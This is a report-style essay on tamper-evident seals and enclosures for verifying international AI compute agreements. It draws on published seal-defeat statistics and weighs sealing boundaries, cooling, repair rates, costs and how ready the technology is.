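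TamperSec, a start-up founded by Jonathan Happel, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. The company says in a recruitment post that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but the post gives no test results to support this. The job descriptions mention sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding, which suggests a design related to the meshes in cryptographic modules. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still listed the company's enclosures among proposed ways to verify AI agreements.

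Large chipmakers are also adding tamper protection to some of their products. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reported in November that AMD had introduced chips with a second layer of silicon bonded across the whole back of the main chip. This layer contains sensors, and if someone removes or tampers with it, the chip will not start.

AMD is selling the chips for uses such as defence and data-centre networking. They are a type of FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture, so they cannot replace the large accelerators that train AI models. They might suit the rule-checking processor in a flexHEG enclosure, because the flexHEG proposal suggests using FPGAs whose configuration both sides can audit. The protective layer would be harder to audit, since AMD would have to let a rival state examine its design.

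## How quickly seals have been defeated in tests

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, which worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1992, tried to get past seals and enclosures without leaving a trace. The team defeated every seal it studied, usually within minutes and with tools that anyone could buy. Johnston later headed a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2011), its other targets included voting machines and fingerprint scanners.

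What these results mean for a sealed server depends on what the team counted as a defeat, what it timed, and how carefully anyone would have inspected the seals afterwards.

### How the team worked

In a vulnerability assessment, specialists try to defeat a security device and then suggest ways to improve it. Johnston (2005) says in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that cynics, tinkerers and loophole finders tend to be good at this. The Los Alamos team included physicists, mechanical technicians, an artist, an industrial psychologist, a former car-body repairer and students with security clearances.

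The team began by finding out how people used a seal in practice, because managers and manufacturers often didn't fully know. It then experimented with the seal, collected ideas for attacks without criticising any of them, developed the most promising ones and looked for countermeasures. The last steps were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, and rigorously test both the attacks and the countermeasures. Sponsors would rarely pay for these steps, which are expensive, are hard to make realistic and tend to make security managers uncomfortable.

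The team counted a seal as defeated if the usual inspection for that type of seal would find nothing wrong afterwards. The result therefore depends on the inspection as well as the hardware. A seal that is easy to defeat when inspectors only glance at it can be much harder to defeat when they take it apart.

The team timed one practised person working alone with low-tech tools. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) defines these as fairly cheap tools and supplies that the public can buy, sometimes supplemented by work from an ordinary machine shop. Some of the attacks needed the manual skill of an average artist or craftsman. The times exclude any preparation done away from the container, as *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains.

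In *Tamper-Indicating Seals for Nuclear Disarmament and Hazardous Waste Management* (Johnston, 2001), an attacker counted as "practised" only if they had recently rehearsed the whole attack at least eight times and its hardest parts at least twelve times. They also had to make three attempts in a row, at least two of which would very probably escape detection. For the hardest attacks, reaching this standard could take more than 50 attempts. Someone with less practice might still succeed, but more slowly.

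### From 94 seals to 244

The 1996 study covered 94 seals. Nearly a third were adhesive tapes, and most of the others were cables, wires, bolts, metal ribbons and plastic seals. Only two were passive fibre-optic seals and three were electronic. The team demonstrated 132 successful attacks, which took between three seconds and about two hours. One person could carry everything needed for any one attack, sometimes in a pocket.

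The sample grew over the next ten years, to 198 seals in *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) and 244 in results the team published in 2006.

| Year published | Seals | Successful attacks | Attacks included in the average | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 94 | 132 | All | 4.3 minutes | Not given |
| 2003 | 198 | 289 | All | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
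| 2006 | 244 | 393 | Fastest for each seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |

The earlier averages include slow attacks on seals that the team could also defeat more quickly, so the fall in the mean from about four minutes to 1.4 minutes doesn't show that seals got worse or that the team got faster. The 2006 figures are more useful for judging a seal because a real attacker would probably choose the fastest method available.

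Half of the 244 seals were defeated within 43 seconds. The mean time was about twice as long because some seals took much longer, although none lasted more than about 30 minutes. Tools and supplies cost a mean of $78 and a median of $5. Attacking another seal of the same design cost 62 cents on average, since the attacker already had the tools. If an inspector put the same type of seal on all 1,400 racks in a data centre, the host could therefore learn one attack and reuse it on every rack at little extra cost.

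The team needed an average of 2.3 hours, and a median of 12 minutes, to devise the attack that eventually worked. Johnston and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks were fairly obvious, but said that becoming proficient often took much longer. By 2006 the team had more than a decade of experience, which made planning quicker, so a newcomer would probably need more time. But a state could hire experienced people, and even the slowest attack in the 2003 results took ten days to devise.

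About 19% of the 244 designs, or 46 seals, had a role in nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. These could include seals that countries use to protect their own material from thieves and seals that international inspectors use. The team avoided singling out products, so its published summaries don't show how the IAEA's metal cup seal or COBRA performed.

Nuclear seals may have been somewhat harder to defeat than the others. In the 2001 paper, which covered 120 seals, the mean time to defeat a seal was under eight minutes for those in nuclear use and under five minutes for the whole sample. The team's laboratory had the equipment for sophisticated attacks, but the team never found a nuclear seal that required one.

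### Expensive seals were barely slower to defeat

The team found almost no relationship between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it. The correlation was 0.10, which means price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in defeat times. Each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds on average. If that rate held for expensive seals, a $1,000 seal would take only four or five minutes longer to defeat than one costing almost nothing. The team's rating of how advanced each seal was predicted defeat time only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19.

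These correlations are more informative about cheap mechanical seals than about advanced electronic ones, because only six of the 198 seals in the 2003 results were active. The team had tentatively identified attacks on four others but had not demonstrated them. Prices in the full sample varied by a factor of 10,000, so a few expensive seals could have greatly affected the average increase per dollar. An inspectorate choosing between a cup seal and an RMSA should have tests of those two devices before concluding that the more expensive one is no better.

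Still, there are good reasons to expect electronic seals to disappoint. They have more parts to attack, and Johnston says inspectors tend to believe an electronic reader even when the seal is obviously damaged. In the 2001 paper, Johnston argues that a high-tech seal can outperform a simple one only if its users put more effort into it. But many buyers choose one to reduce the inspectors' workload.

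*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, which Johnston and Warner wrote at Argonne, is especially critical of two cheap protections, mechanical tamper switches and adhesive labels. In their experience, relying on either one is about the same as having no tamper detection. Many servers already have a switch under the lid or a sticker over a screw. These may be useful for warranty claims, but a treaty inspector should give them very little weight.

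### Copying, repair, bypass and poor inspection

The team counted at least 105 ways to attack a seal. An attacker can copy the seal, or open it and then repair or hide the damage. Repair accounted for most of the early successes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997). An attacker can also bypass the seal by going through another part of the container, or exploit mistakes in how people fit, record and inspect the seal.

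Copying a seal is often easier than it sounds, because the copy only has to resemble the original in the features that the inspector checks. A copy of an electronic seal, for example, may only need to give the right response, even if its circuits are different. The number of features the inspector checks can therefore matter more than the number the manufacturer included.

An attacker may also be able to interfere before the seal protects anything, by introducing a defect during manufacture or shipping or by sabotaging the sealing itself. This is a particular concern when the host's staff handle the seals. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) notes that treaty inspectors sometimes have to watch while the facility's own employees fit or remove seals, and that few seals are designed to guard against an installer with a hidden agenda. The same problem would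 arise every day under an AI agreement that let the host's technicians reseal servers after repairs.

### What inspectors notice

At a security seals conference in Santa Barbara, Johnston's team also asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug products one of its undergraduates had opened. The undergraduate had worked quickly with ordinary materials, and the experts did no better than random guessing.

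This test used consumer packaging, which Johnston considers cheap and unimaginative. IAEA inspectors might do much better with a seal that they handle every week and can compare with a photograph. But the result is a reason not to assume that an experienced person will notice tampering.

In another experiment, the team made copies of clay seal impressions like those of the ancient world. Volunteers who tried to pick out the copies were wrong nearly a third of the time. They also called too many genuine impressions fake, even though they knew that only a small minority were fake. The copies were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals on average, which is noticeable when the two are side by side, but modern inspectors seldom have a genuine seal with them to compare.

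A more thorough inspection would have caught many of the team's attacks. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, sort defeats by the most thorough inspection that they would survive:

| Type of defeat | Inspection that it would survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | The usual or recommended procedure |
| 2 | An unusually careful look at the outside |
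| 3 | A careful look at the inside and outside after opening the seal |
| 4 | Examination with the best forensic methods |

The team put about 15% of its 289 attacks in type 4 because it could not think of any method that would detect them. The other 85% would presumably leave evidence that a good laboratory could find, which supports the IAEA's practice of taking cup seals back to Vienna. In the 2001 paper, Johnston expects seals to be much harder to defeat if they are examined after removal, but says that few programmes do this.

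These grades rely heavily on the team's judgement. Sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. Most accepted a demonstration or a look at some attacked seals. A 43-second defeat therefore means that the team expected the attack to go unnoticed in the usual inspection, but it does not measure what percentage of inspectors would have missed it.

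Blind tests can also give misleading results. Johnston and Garcia say that managers often send their best inspectors, who are on high alert and don't follow their usual routine. These inspectors may catch more attacks than they would in their normal work, but they may also reject more genuine seals.

Some seals will look suspicious even if nobody has attacked them. Johnston and colleagues estimate that about 2% of inspected seals are ambiguous, for reasons such as manufacturing defects, fitting mistakes, dead batteries and accidental damage. At a site with 1,400 sealed racks, that would be 28 doubtful seals per inspection. If the inspector was used to accepting that many imperfect seals, a host who broke one might not need to repair it perfectly. The team recommends deciding in advance how to handle ambiguous seals.

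### What the times leave out

The short times can make an attack sound easier than it would be in practice. They exclude rehearsal and are based on an attacker who is not interrupted and an inspector who follows the usual procedure, with no special training in recognising that attack. Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed, since a facility may also have guards, fences and alarms.

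Rehearsal would be only a small obstacle for a patient host. Fifty rehearsals of a two-hour attack would take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Guards are also a small obstacle if the host employs them.

A camera under the inspector's control could be a bigger problem for the attacker, depending on how often it takes pictures. A camera that took one picture every five minutes would have only about a 14% chance of catching an attacker who spent 43 seconds at the seal. It would have a better chance of catching the work inside the server, which would probably take longer. Continuous recording would catch both if someone watched the recording and understood it. Johnston warns that people often overestimate video surveillance, because few security staff have training in observation or in how intruders distract attention.

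Other test conditions made the seals look stronger than they would be against a state. The timed attacks used one person and simple tools. Owners often gave the team a single sample and wanted it back undamaged, but Johnston and Garcia say an effective assessment may need dozens or even hundreds of samples. The team also had limited time and money, and could never be sure it had found the best attack. A state that hosts AI servers would have none of these limits, and Johnston and colleagues warn that the same is true of the opponent in a nuclear treaty.

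The defeat times therefore do not reliably predict how long an attack on a particular server would take. They suggest more strongly that inspectors should not rely on an untested seal, however advanced it looks.

Nearly all these figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of ordinary seals because they were developing anti-evidence seals as an alternative. They rated some of their own prototypes as high security but acknowledged that these ratings were speculation. However, the 2001 paper cites several outside reports, including some from the 1960s and 1970s, that reached similar conclusions about how vulnerable seals are. It also describes an informal consensus among other specialists that simple attacks can defeat most or all seals.

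### Fixes that users seldom adopt

The team found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of its attacks and feasible but more difficult ones for another 27%. The 2003 results were almost the same, at 58% and 30%. Some countermeasures required small changes to the seal, but more often users had to change how they fitted and inspected it. For example, an inspector could carry a genuine seal for comparison, and the organisation could dispose of used seals more carefully so that nobody could use the parts to make copies.

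Training inspectors could help a great deal. Johnston says that they are often told only to look for signs of tampering, even in critical applications. His team would rather show them examples of attacked seals and explain the most likely attacks on the type they use. Some managers worry about sharing this information with junior staff, but Johnston thinks the benefits usually outweigh the risk, since a disloyal inspector could do a lot of damage without it.

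The 60% figure applies to individual attacks, and a seal is only as secure as its defence against the most effective one. If each attack independently had an 87% chance of having a workable fix, a seal with three known attacks would have only about a two-in-three chance that all three could be fixed. Fixes also need testing, because a change to the seal or the procedure can introduce a new weakness. Johnston and Garcia recommend a new assessment after such changes but say this rarely happens.

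Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, report that users almost never make the simple changes that could greatly improve a seal. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed by an attack, relax when they hear that a simple countermeasure exists, and then never introduce it. Some managers also fear that a change would amount to admitting past negligence.

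This experience partly explains why Johnston and Warner call many seal programmes largely "Security Theater", measures that look protective but do little to stop a determined adversary. They list 25 warning signs, such as urgency to put a device into use, strong enthusiasm among its developers and a lack of scrutiny by people who think like attackers. In their opinion, which they accept others may not share, 16 of the 25 often apply to a typical nuclear seal programme, compared with six for the rule that at least two people must be present during sensitive nuclear work. They also say that all the problems with seals could be fixed, given enough time, resources and willingness to admit to them.

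Most enclosure designs for AI hardware are not yet final, which gives their developers an advantage. Johnston's team repeatedly complained that it received seals only when they were ready for production, when hardly anyone was willing to change them. Fixing a vulnerability is much cheaper in a prototype than after the manufacturer has fitted 100,000 devices.

### A better result for the ultrasonic-optical bolt

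The ultrasonic bolt for spent-fuel casks was assessed at a better stage, before its designers had finalized the design. Littmann and colleagues call the result "positive". In October 2014, the IAEA classified the system as Category A, which apparently means it is approved for routine use.

This is encouraging, but the published summary does not identify the testers, describe their attacks or give any defeat times. "Positive" could mean that the testers failed to defeat the bolt, or that they found weaknesses which the designers then fixed. In the 2005 article, Johnston argues that every security device has vulnerabilities, so an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be repeated. The bolt's result therefore doesn't contradict the Los Alamos findings, and it can't be compared directly with the median defeat time of 43 seconds.

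The Los Alamos figures also don't show how well newer seals would perform. The results for 244 seals were published in 2006, long before the IAEA introduced its field verifiable passive seal or began installing the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. The agency has described the passive seal's features and reported its progress in installing the active one, but that is not the same kind of evidence as a test by skilled attackers.

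Sandia's published tests of its puck seal don't fill this gap either. Johnston considers tests of strength and durability useful but separate from a vulnerability assessment.

Developers have good reason not to publish every detail of an attack, because a host could use them. Johnston and Garcia suggest that assessors instead publish a summary without the sensitive details. They recommend reporting, among other things, the testers' qualifications and conflicts of interest, the number of attacks tried, the time and cost of preparing and carrying out each one, and any inside information used. The parties to an AI agreement could require such a summary for every seal they consider and keep the full report for the people who design the inspections.

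## Where to put the seal on AI hardware: chip, board, tray, rack or room

A seal on an AI server is useless if technicians can't cool, wire and repair the machine behind it, even if the seal resists every known attack. How hard that work is depends on what the inspector chooses to enclose. A seal around a single chip rarely has to come off, but it is so close to the heat source that it can interfere with cooling. Sealing a whole room avoids that problem, but people go in and out all day, so the seal would have to be opened often.

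The table compares five boundaries at a site with 100,000 accelerators. It assumes four accelerators per tray, 72 per rack and one seal per unit, although a tray with several removable panels would need more.

| Boundary | Seals needed | What an intruder can reach from outside | Heat and cables | Repairs | Existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | Board wiring, power supply, network | Heat must cross the seal or go around it | Replace the chip with its seal | Mostly new chips only |
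| Board | Up to 100,000 | Links to other boards | Cover must fit around the cooling | Replace the board with its seal | Possible, with a cover for each model |
| Tray | 25,000 | Cables between trays | Vents or coolant pipes | Open or swap the tray | Possible during servicing |
| Rack | About 1,400 | Cables between racks | Large vents or pipes | Open the rack for any repair inside | Easier, because many racks share a standard size |
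| Room | One for each little-used door, hatch or duct | Outside cables, but staff inside can reach everything | Existing building systems | Staff enter daily | Easiest |

The right boundary also depends on what the seal is for. An intact chip seal helps protect a signing key, but it doesn't show where the chip has been, because the host could move the chip without breaking the seal. An intact rack seal shows that no accelerator has left through the door, but the inspector would still have to check the rack's walls. To show that the rack hasn't moved, the inspector could loop the seal's wire around a fixed part of the building, as IAEA inspectors do with spent-fuel casks.

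### What an intruder could reach from outside

A seal around the chip alone leaves the board's wiring and power supply exposed. An intruder could use these to, for example, disturb the voltage while the chip checks its firmware. Changing the chip's own circuits is much harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably take something like a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire circuits at a microscopic scale. The manufacturer could also seal the chip early in the supply chain, before anyone can tamper with it on its way to the data centre.

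Encryption can protect data that crosses the boundary, but it uses computing power. The same report roughly estimates that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with about 3% for the links to neighbouring accelerators and about 0.5% for the route to the wider network. Encryption therefore takes much more computing power when the boundary leaves the memory outside than when it surrounds a whole rack. This advantage of large boundaries is shrinking, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack already encrypts the links between its processors.

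Larger boundaries also give an intruder access to more accelerators for each seal defeated. A host that wanted to use 10,000 accelerators secretly would have to defeat 2,500 tray seals but only about 140 rack seals. A rack also has more wall area where an intruder could find a weak spot.

An inspector could use two boundaries together. A sealed tray would make it harder to bring delicate tools close to a protected chip, and a tag on each board inside would let the inspector confirm that nobody had swapped the board. But the inspector would have more things to check.

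### Getting the heat out

Seventy-two B200 accelerators give off about 86 kilowatts of heat at their maximum of 1,200 watts each. Air has to flow past each chip at about 66 litres a second to carry away that heat while warming by 15 °C. Water needs to flow at only about 19 millilitres a second, because it holds far more heat for its volume.

Air cooling needs much larger holes in the enclosure than liquid cooling. If air moves at 3 metres a second and water at 1 metre a second, each chip needs either an air vent about 15 centimetres square or a pipe about 5 millimetres wide. A rack of 72 chips needs either 1.6 square metres of vent or a pipe about 4 centimetres wide. Both systems also need an outlet of similar size. Liquid-cooled racks should therefore be much easier to enclose, and Nvidia's NVL72 already needs liquid cooling to fit 72 accelerators into one rack.

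For air-cooled machines, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests filling the vents with metal-coated foam. Air could pass through the foam, but an intruder would have no straight path inside, and a radio sensor could detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would also slow the air, so the fans would use more power. Dust collecting in the foam would slow the air further, so the foam would eventually need cleaning or replacement.

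A simpler option is to bend the air duct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risks, describes bent ducts in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The ducts carry air, water and cables in and out of a metal enclosure for eight racks, and each has at least two right-angled bends. MIRI designed the bends to block hidden radio signals, but they would also stop a rigid probe. A thin flexible tool might still get through, so the inspector would need to check the ducts as well as the doors.

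Coolant pipes could pass through the wall of an enclosure, with a protective layer that lets only liquid through. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no pipe would lead from the building to the chips. But the coolant inside would have to run warmer than the building's water, and the enclosure might need its own pump. If that pump failed, nobody could reach it without breaking the seal.

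MIRI proposes letting the water fall through the air into a transparent tank. The gap would stop sound signals from travelling along the water and expose any cable hidden in the pipe, but it would also add another place for leaks.

Heat is hardest to manage at the chip boundary. A seal between the chip and the metal plate that cools it would have to conduct heat extremely well. On a 1,200-watt chip with a face of 16 square centimetres, a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick would make the chip more than 300 °C hotter, which would destroy it. The same thickness of silicon would add about half a degree. Ordinary adhesive seals therefore can't go across the face of the chip, but they could go around the edge, where they would show whether anyone had lifted the cooling plate.

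Power and data cables need holes too, but the holes can be small. An inspector could fix each cable in a collar and run the seal's loop through the collar, so that nobody could pull the cable out and use the hole.

### How often a seal has to come off

The number of openings a year is the number of sealed units multiplied by the service rate. If a site has 10,000 trays and technicians open 10% of them each year, that makes 1,000 openings, or nearly three a day.

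The 10% is only an illustration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. This rate comes from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3, when 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, each accelerator would fail about 0.175 times a year, so 10,000 trays of four accelerators would have about 7,000 failures a year, or 19 a day.

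The real number of openings is probably lower, because technicians can fix some interruptions with a restart or a new cable. The figure also comes from an older chip. But better data seem scarce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (April 2026) found no failure rate specific to accelerators that serve users. A reasonable low estimate is therefore 10% of trays a year, and a reasonable high estimate is Meta's rate.

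At the larger site, which has 25,000 trays, technicians would open trays about 7 times a day at the low rate and 48 times at the high rate. Sealing a larger unit, such as a rack instead of a tray, reduces the number of seals but not the number of repairs, and each repair then exposes more hardware. The following table shows how many sealed units technicians would open at least once between inspections six months apart, if failures happen at random.

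| Sealed unit | Number at the site | Opened at the low rate | Opened at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 25,000 | 5% | 30% |
| Rack | About 1,400 | 59% | Over 99% |
| Enclosure of eight racks | About 175 | Over 99% | All |

Sealing racks takes fewer seals than sealing trays, but most rack seals would not last from one visit to the next. At least 70% of tray seals would still be intact, even at the high rate. For servers in use, this is a strong reason to seal trays despite the extra seals.

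### Watching repairs, adding spares or swapping trays

The most direct solution is for an inspector to watch each repair and reseal the unit afterwards. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider this for pods, which are groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together. They say someone still needs to study how much this would slow the data centre.

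If each repair took an hour of an inspector's time, the site would need one inspector on duty for most of the day at the low rate. At the high rate, it would need six inspectors working eight-hour shifts every day, or perhaps nine on the payroll. A treaty covering 30 such sites would then need about 270 inspectors just to watch repairs, nearly as many as the IAEA regularly has in the field worldwide.

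Another solution is to put spare accelerators in each sealed rack and leave failed ones where they are. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory for the same reason. Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware might also be able to prove that a chip reported as failed is switched off, so that the host can't secretly use it.

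At the high rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would lose about six in six months. It would need 13 spares, or 18% of its accelerators, to have a 99% chance of getting through that period without running short. If only a fifth of the interruptions were permanent failures, four spares, or about 6%, would be enough.

Setting aside spares would cost much more than having inspectors watch repairs. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so 1,400 racks would cost $5.6 billion, and keeping 6% to 18% of that hardware as spares would cost roughly $300 million to $1 billion. Watching every repair would cost about $18 million a year, even at the high rate and a generous $1,000 per repair. The main obstacle to observed repairs is therefore likely to be the host's reluctance to have foreign inspectors in the data hall every day.

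Spares also work better in some machines than in others. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, where a failed chip can also disrupt the routes between its neighbours.

A third solution would be to swap whole trays. Technicians would pull out a failed tray with its seal intact, slide in a verified and sealed spare, and send the failed one to a repair room where both sides can watch. Harack and colleagues propose a joint facility for checking hardware, which could also handle repairs. At the high rate, if each repair took two weeks, about 670 trays would be away at any time, so the site would need spares for 2.7% of its trays. Swapping trays costs more than watching repairs in the hall but much less than filling every rack with spares. It also keeps inspectors away from running machines.

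Swapping a failed tray would be difficult if it contained secret data. The host would want to erase the tray's storage before anyone else handled it, but a broken tray might not respond to an erase command. The two sides could agree to have technicians remove the drives and destroy them while an inspector watches.

Harack and colleagues also describe a more extreme version, in which inspectors verify a small data centre inside a shipping container and the host then takes it to a secret location. The host would have to leave failures unrepaired or bring the whole container back for repair and inspection. Without repairs, it would lose about 16% of its accelerators in the first year at the high failure rate. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative, but it might appeal to a military that would never let inspectors visit its bases.

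### Ports, hatches and doors

An inspector can avoid many repair problems by sealing parts that nobody needs to touch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes grouping accelerators into pods of, for example, 128 and severely limiting the data that can pass in and out. A pod could still send text answers to users, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to join other pods efficiently in a large training run.

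The report suggests using cameras and inspections to check that nobody changes these limits. Seals on the unused network ports would be a cheap addition. They wouldn't block airflow, and technicians could replace a failed accelerator without breaking them. But they wouldn't show whether someone had added a hidden connection inside the pod, such as a radio.

The same approach works for a room. Seals could go on emergency exits, roof hatches and empty cable ducts, though a seal on the main door would be pointless. MIRI also suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack. The plate would be a simple passive seal for the floor, because it would shatter if someone drilled up from below.

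People and cameras would need to watch the main door. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having inspectors continuously watch for AI chips entering or leaving a data centre, as they did at the exits of missile factories under arms control treaties. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining tamper-evident cameras and entry controls, which outsiders could check, with signed statements from the chips about their software. The statements would help because a camera can show a technician opening a rack but not what program the rack is running.

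### Switched-off and stored accelerators

Accelerators in storage avoid nearly all of these problems. They give off no heat, need no cables and rarely need repairs. A crate of them in a cool storeroom is about as close as AI hardware gets to a cask of spent fuel, and nuclear seals could be used on it with few changes. At 100 accelerators per crate, the whole site would need 1,000 seals, and nobody would have to open the crates until the agreement allowed it.

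The inspector would first have to check that the crates contained working accelerators and not dummies. This would mean switching on at least some of the boards and checking their identities, which is much easier before they go into storage.

For a short pause, it would be quicker to leave the racks in place and seal a cover over the power connection. But the host might open the back of the rack and attach another power supply. In a liquid-cooled rack, the inspector could also close the coolant valve and seal it shut. The host would then need to restore both power and cooling, and 86 kilowatts of cooling is hard to improvise without anyone noticing.

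If a $4 million rack has a useful life of four years, leaving it idle wastes about $1 million a year, or $1.4 billion across the whole site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers switching chips off suitable mainly for emergencies and transitions. Two states that wanted to stop a dangerous training run quickly could seal the power connections within days, then gradually return racks to use as better monitoring became available.

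### Adding seals to existing machines

If an agreement came suddenly, most of the relevant accelerators would already be in data centres, so protection built into new chips would come years too late for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a secure processor and enclosure fitted beside an existing chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Inspectors would also have to find the existing chips, which is harder than fitting something to new ones as they leave the factory.

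A seal around a larger unit, such as a rack, is quicker to add because its design depends less on the details of each chip. The open MGX standard, which the NVL72 uses, sets the dimensions of racks and trays, so one enclosure design could fit machines from several manufacturers.

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that added verification equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to deploy. For a $4 million rack, the 1% target allows $40,000. At $3,000 per electronic seal, one seal on the rack would cost less than 0.1% of the rack's price, one on each of its 18 trays would cost 1.4%, and one on every accelerator would cost 5.4%. Passive seals at $1 to $100 each would meet the 1% target at any boundary from chip to room, not counting the inspectors' time.

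MIRI estimates that the parts for its eight-rack enclosure would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The raw steel for the panels would cost less than $500, and electrical filters and radio equipment would probably account for most of the rest. MIRI assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections, which it expects to cost more than the enclosure.

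### The host's fear of the inspector's electronics

An active seal is a small computer, often with a radio, that the host would get from a rival. The host has good reason to worry about what else the seal might do near a computer that holds its most valuable models. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a running AI model, even when the chip uses confidential computing, which is supposed to hide its work from outsiders. Power readings averaged over longer periods don't carry the same risk.

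Sensors could also reveal the location of a secret facility. Harack and colleagues describe how the inspecting state could create an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake in several places, then calculate the sensors' location from when they detected each one. The inspector rarely needs to know the exact second of an opening, so a seal could reduce this risk by recording times only to the nearest minute. Earthquake waves travel several hundred kilometres in a minute, so the calculated location would be very imprecise.

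The host could ask to examine the device, but might not find a hidden weakness. Cankaya describes research in which a weakness was created through tiny changes to the chemical make-up of the silicon, with no extra circuits, and was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent about 30 years trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

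Cankaya proposes controlling what the device can send. The device's messages travel along an optical fibre, and a simple glass splitter gives the host a copy. The host's equipment then converts each message to an electrical signal and back to light, and sends it on at a time the device can't control. This removes any information hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter lets the inspector's device check that the host hasn't changed the message.

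A seal needs to send less data than a network tap, so the host could restrict its output much more tightly. If the seal could send only one bit an hour, meaning "closed" or "opened", it could leak at most about one kilobyte a year, which is far too little to steal a large model. But it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than 11 days, so the host would still want to keep the seal away from any place where it could pick up a key.

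Passive seals avoid most of this trouble, because a metal cup or a bundle of optical fibres has no power, memory or transmitter. Harack and colleagues say that most ways of making hardware tamper-evident would have no effect on the host's security. The host can X-ray passive seals or take a few samples apart, and these checks would still matter because someone could hide a tiny circuit in a seal. The host would also want to control the camera or reader that the inspector brings into the hall, perhaps by supplying the light and letting the inspector photograph only the seal.

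If the inspector does need electronics, transparent packaging might help both sides. MIRI suggests setting the parts in clear resin with reflective particles. The host could see which components were inside, and the particles would give the inspector a fingerprint to check, as in Sandia's reflective particle tag. The packaging wouldn't, however, reveal a weakness inside one of the chips.

For these reasons, a passive seal on each tray and an active device at the edge of the room may be easier to negotiate than an active seal on every tray. The inspector would not know exactly when each tray was opened, but cameras at the doors and in the aisles could supply much of that information.

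### How ready the technology is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which first appeared in November 2024, rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible and estimates that they would take one to five years, or until between late 2025 and late 2029. This broad category includes video surveillance, seals or packaging on the chips, and possibly signed reports from the chips themselves. Cameras and simple seals already exist, but new chip packaging might well take the full five years.

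*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a similar estimate of one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres. It puts the work of adapting existing methods at only two to ten person-years, including a study of how data centres handle security and maintenance, tests in realistic conditions and, ideally, attacks by outside specialists. At the low end, two engineers could do it in a year, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for delay.

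Cankaya is more pessimistic about seals, and doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state hasn't tampered with unguarded hardware. Cankaya's design uses seals only as an extra layer, while cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment all the time. This view is compatible with the shorter estimates, because a seal can be ready to install long before anyone can rely on it alone. Cankaya's caution seems justified, given how quickly specialists have defeated ordinary seals.

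None of these proposals reports a trial of a seal on an AI accelerator, tray or rack. Nobody has yet built MIRI's enclosure, and MIRI expects states to want a prototype that specialists can attack before they trust the design. The closest published test is probably the ten-day radio experiment by Staat and colleagues, which used an ordinary server.

A data-centre operator could run a first trial without a treaty by putting cheap loop seals on 400 trays for six months and recording how often technicians broke them, how long resealing took and how many seals failed because of heat or vibration. Technicians would open trays about 20 times at the low service rate and about 140 times at the high rate, so even a trial of this size would show which rate is closer to the truth. Specialists could also attack some of the trays while the operator's staff worked as normal.

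## How much assurance sealed servers can give a treaty inspector

Specialists can defeat an ordinary seal in about a minute, so an intact seal on one server is weak evidence that nobody has opened the server. Thousands of intact seals might be better evidence, because to cheat secretly a host may have to open many servers without being caught once.

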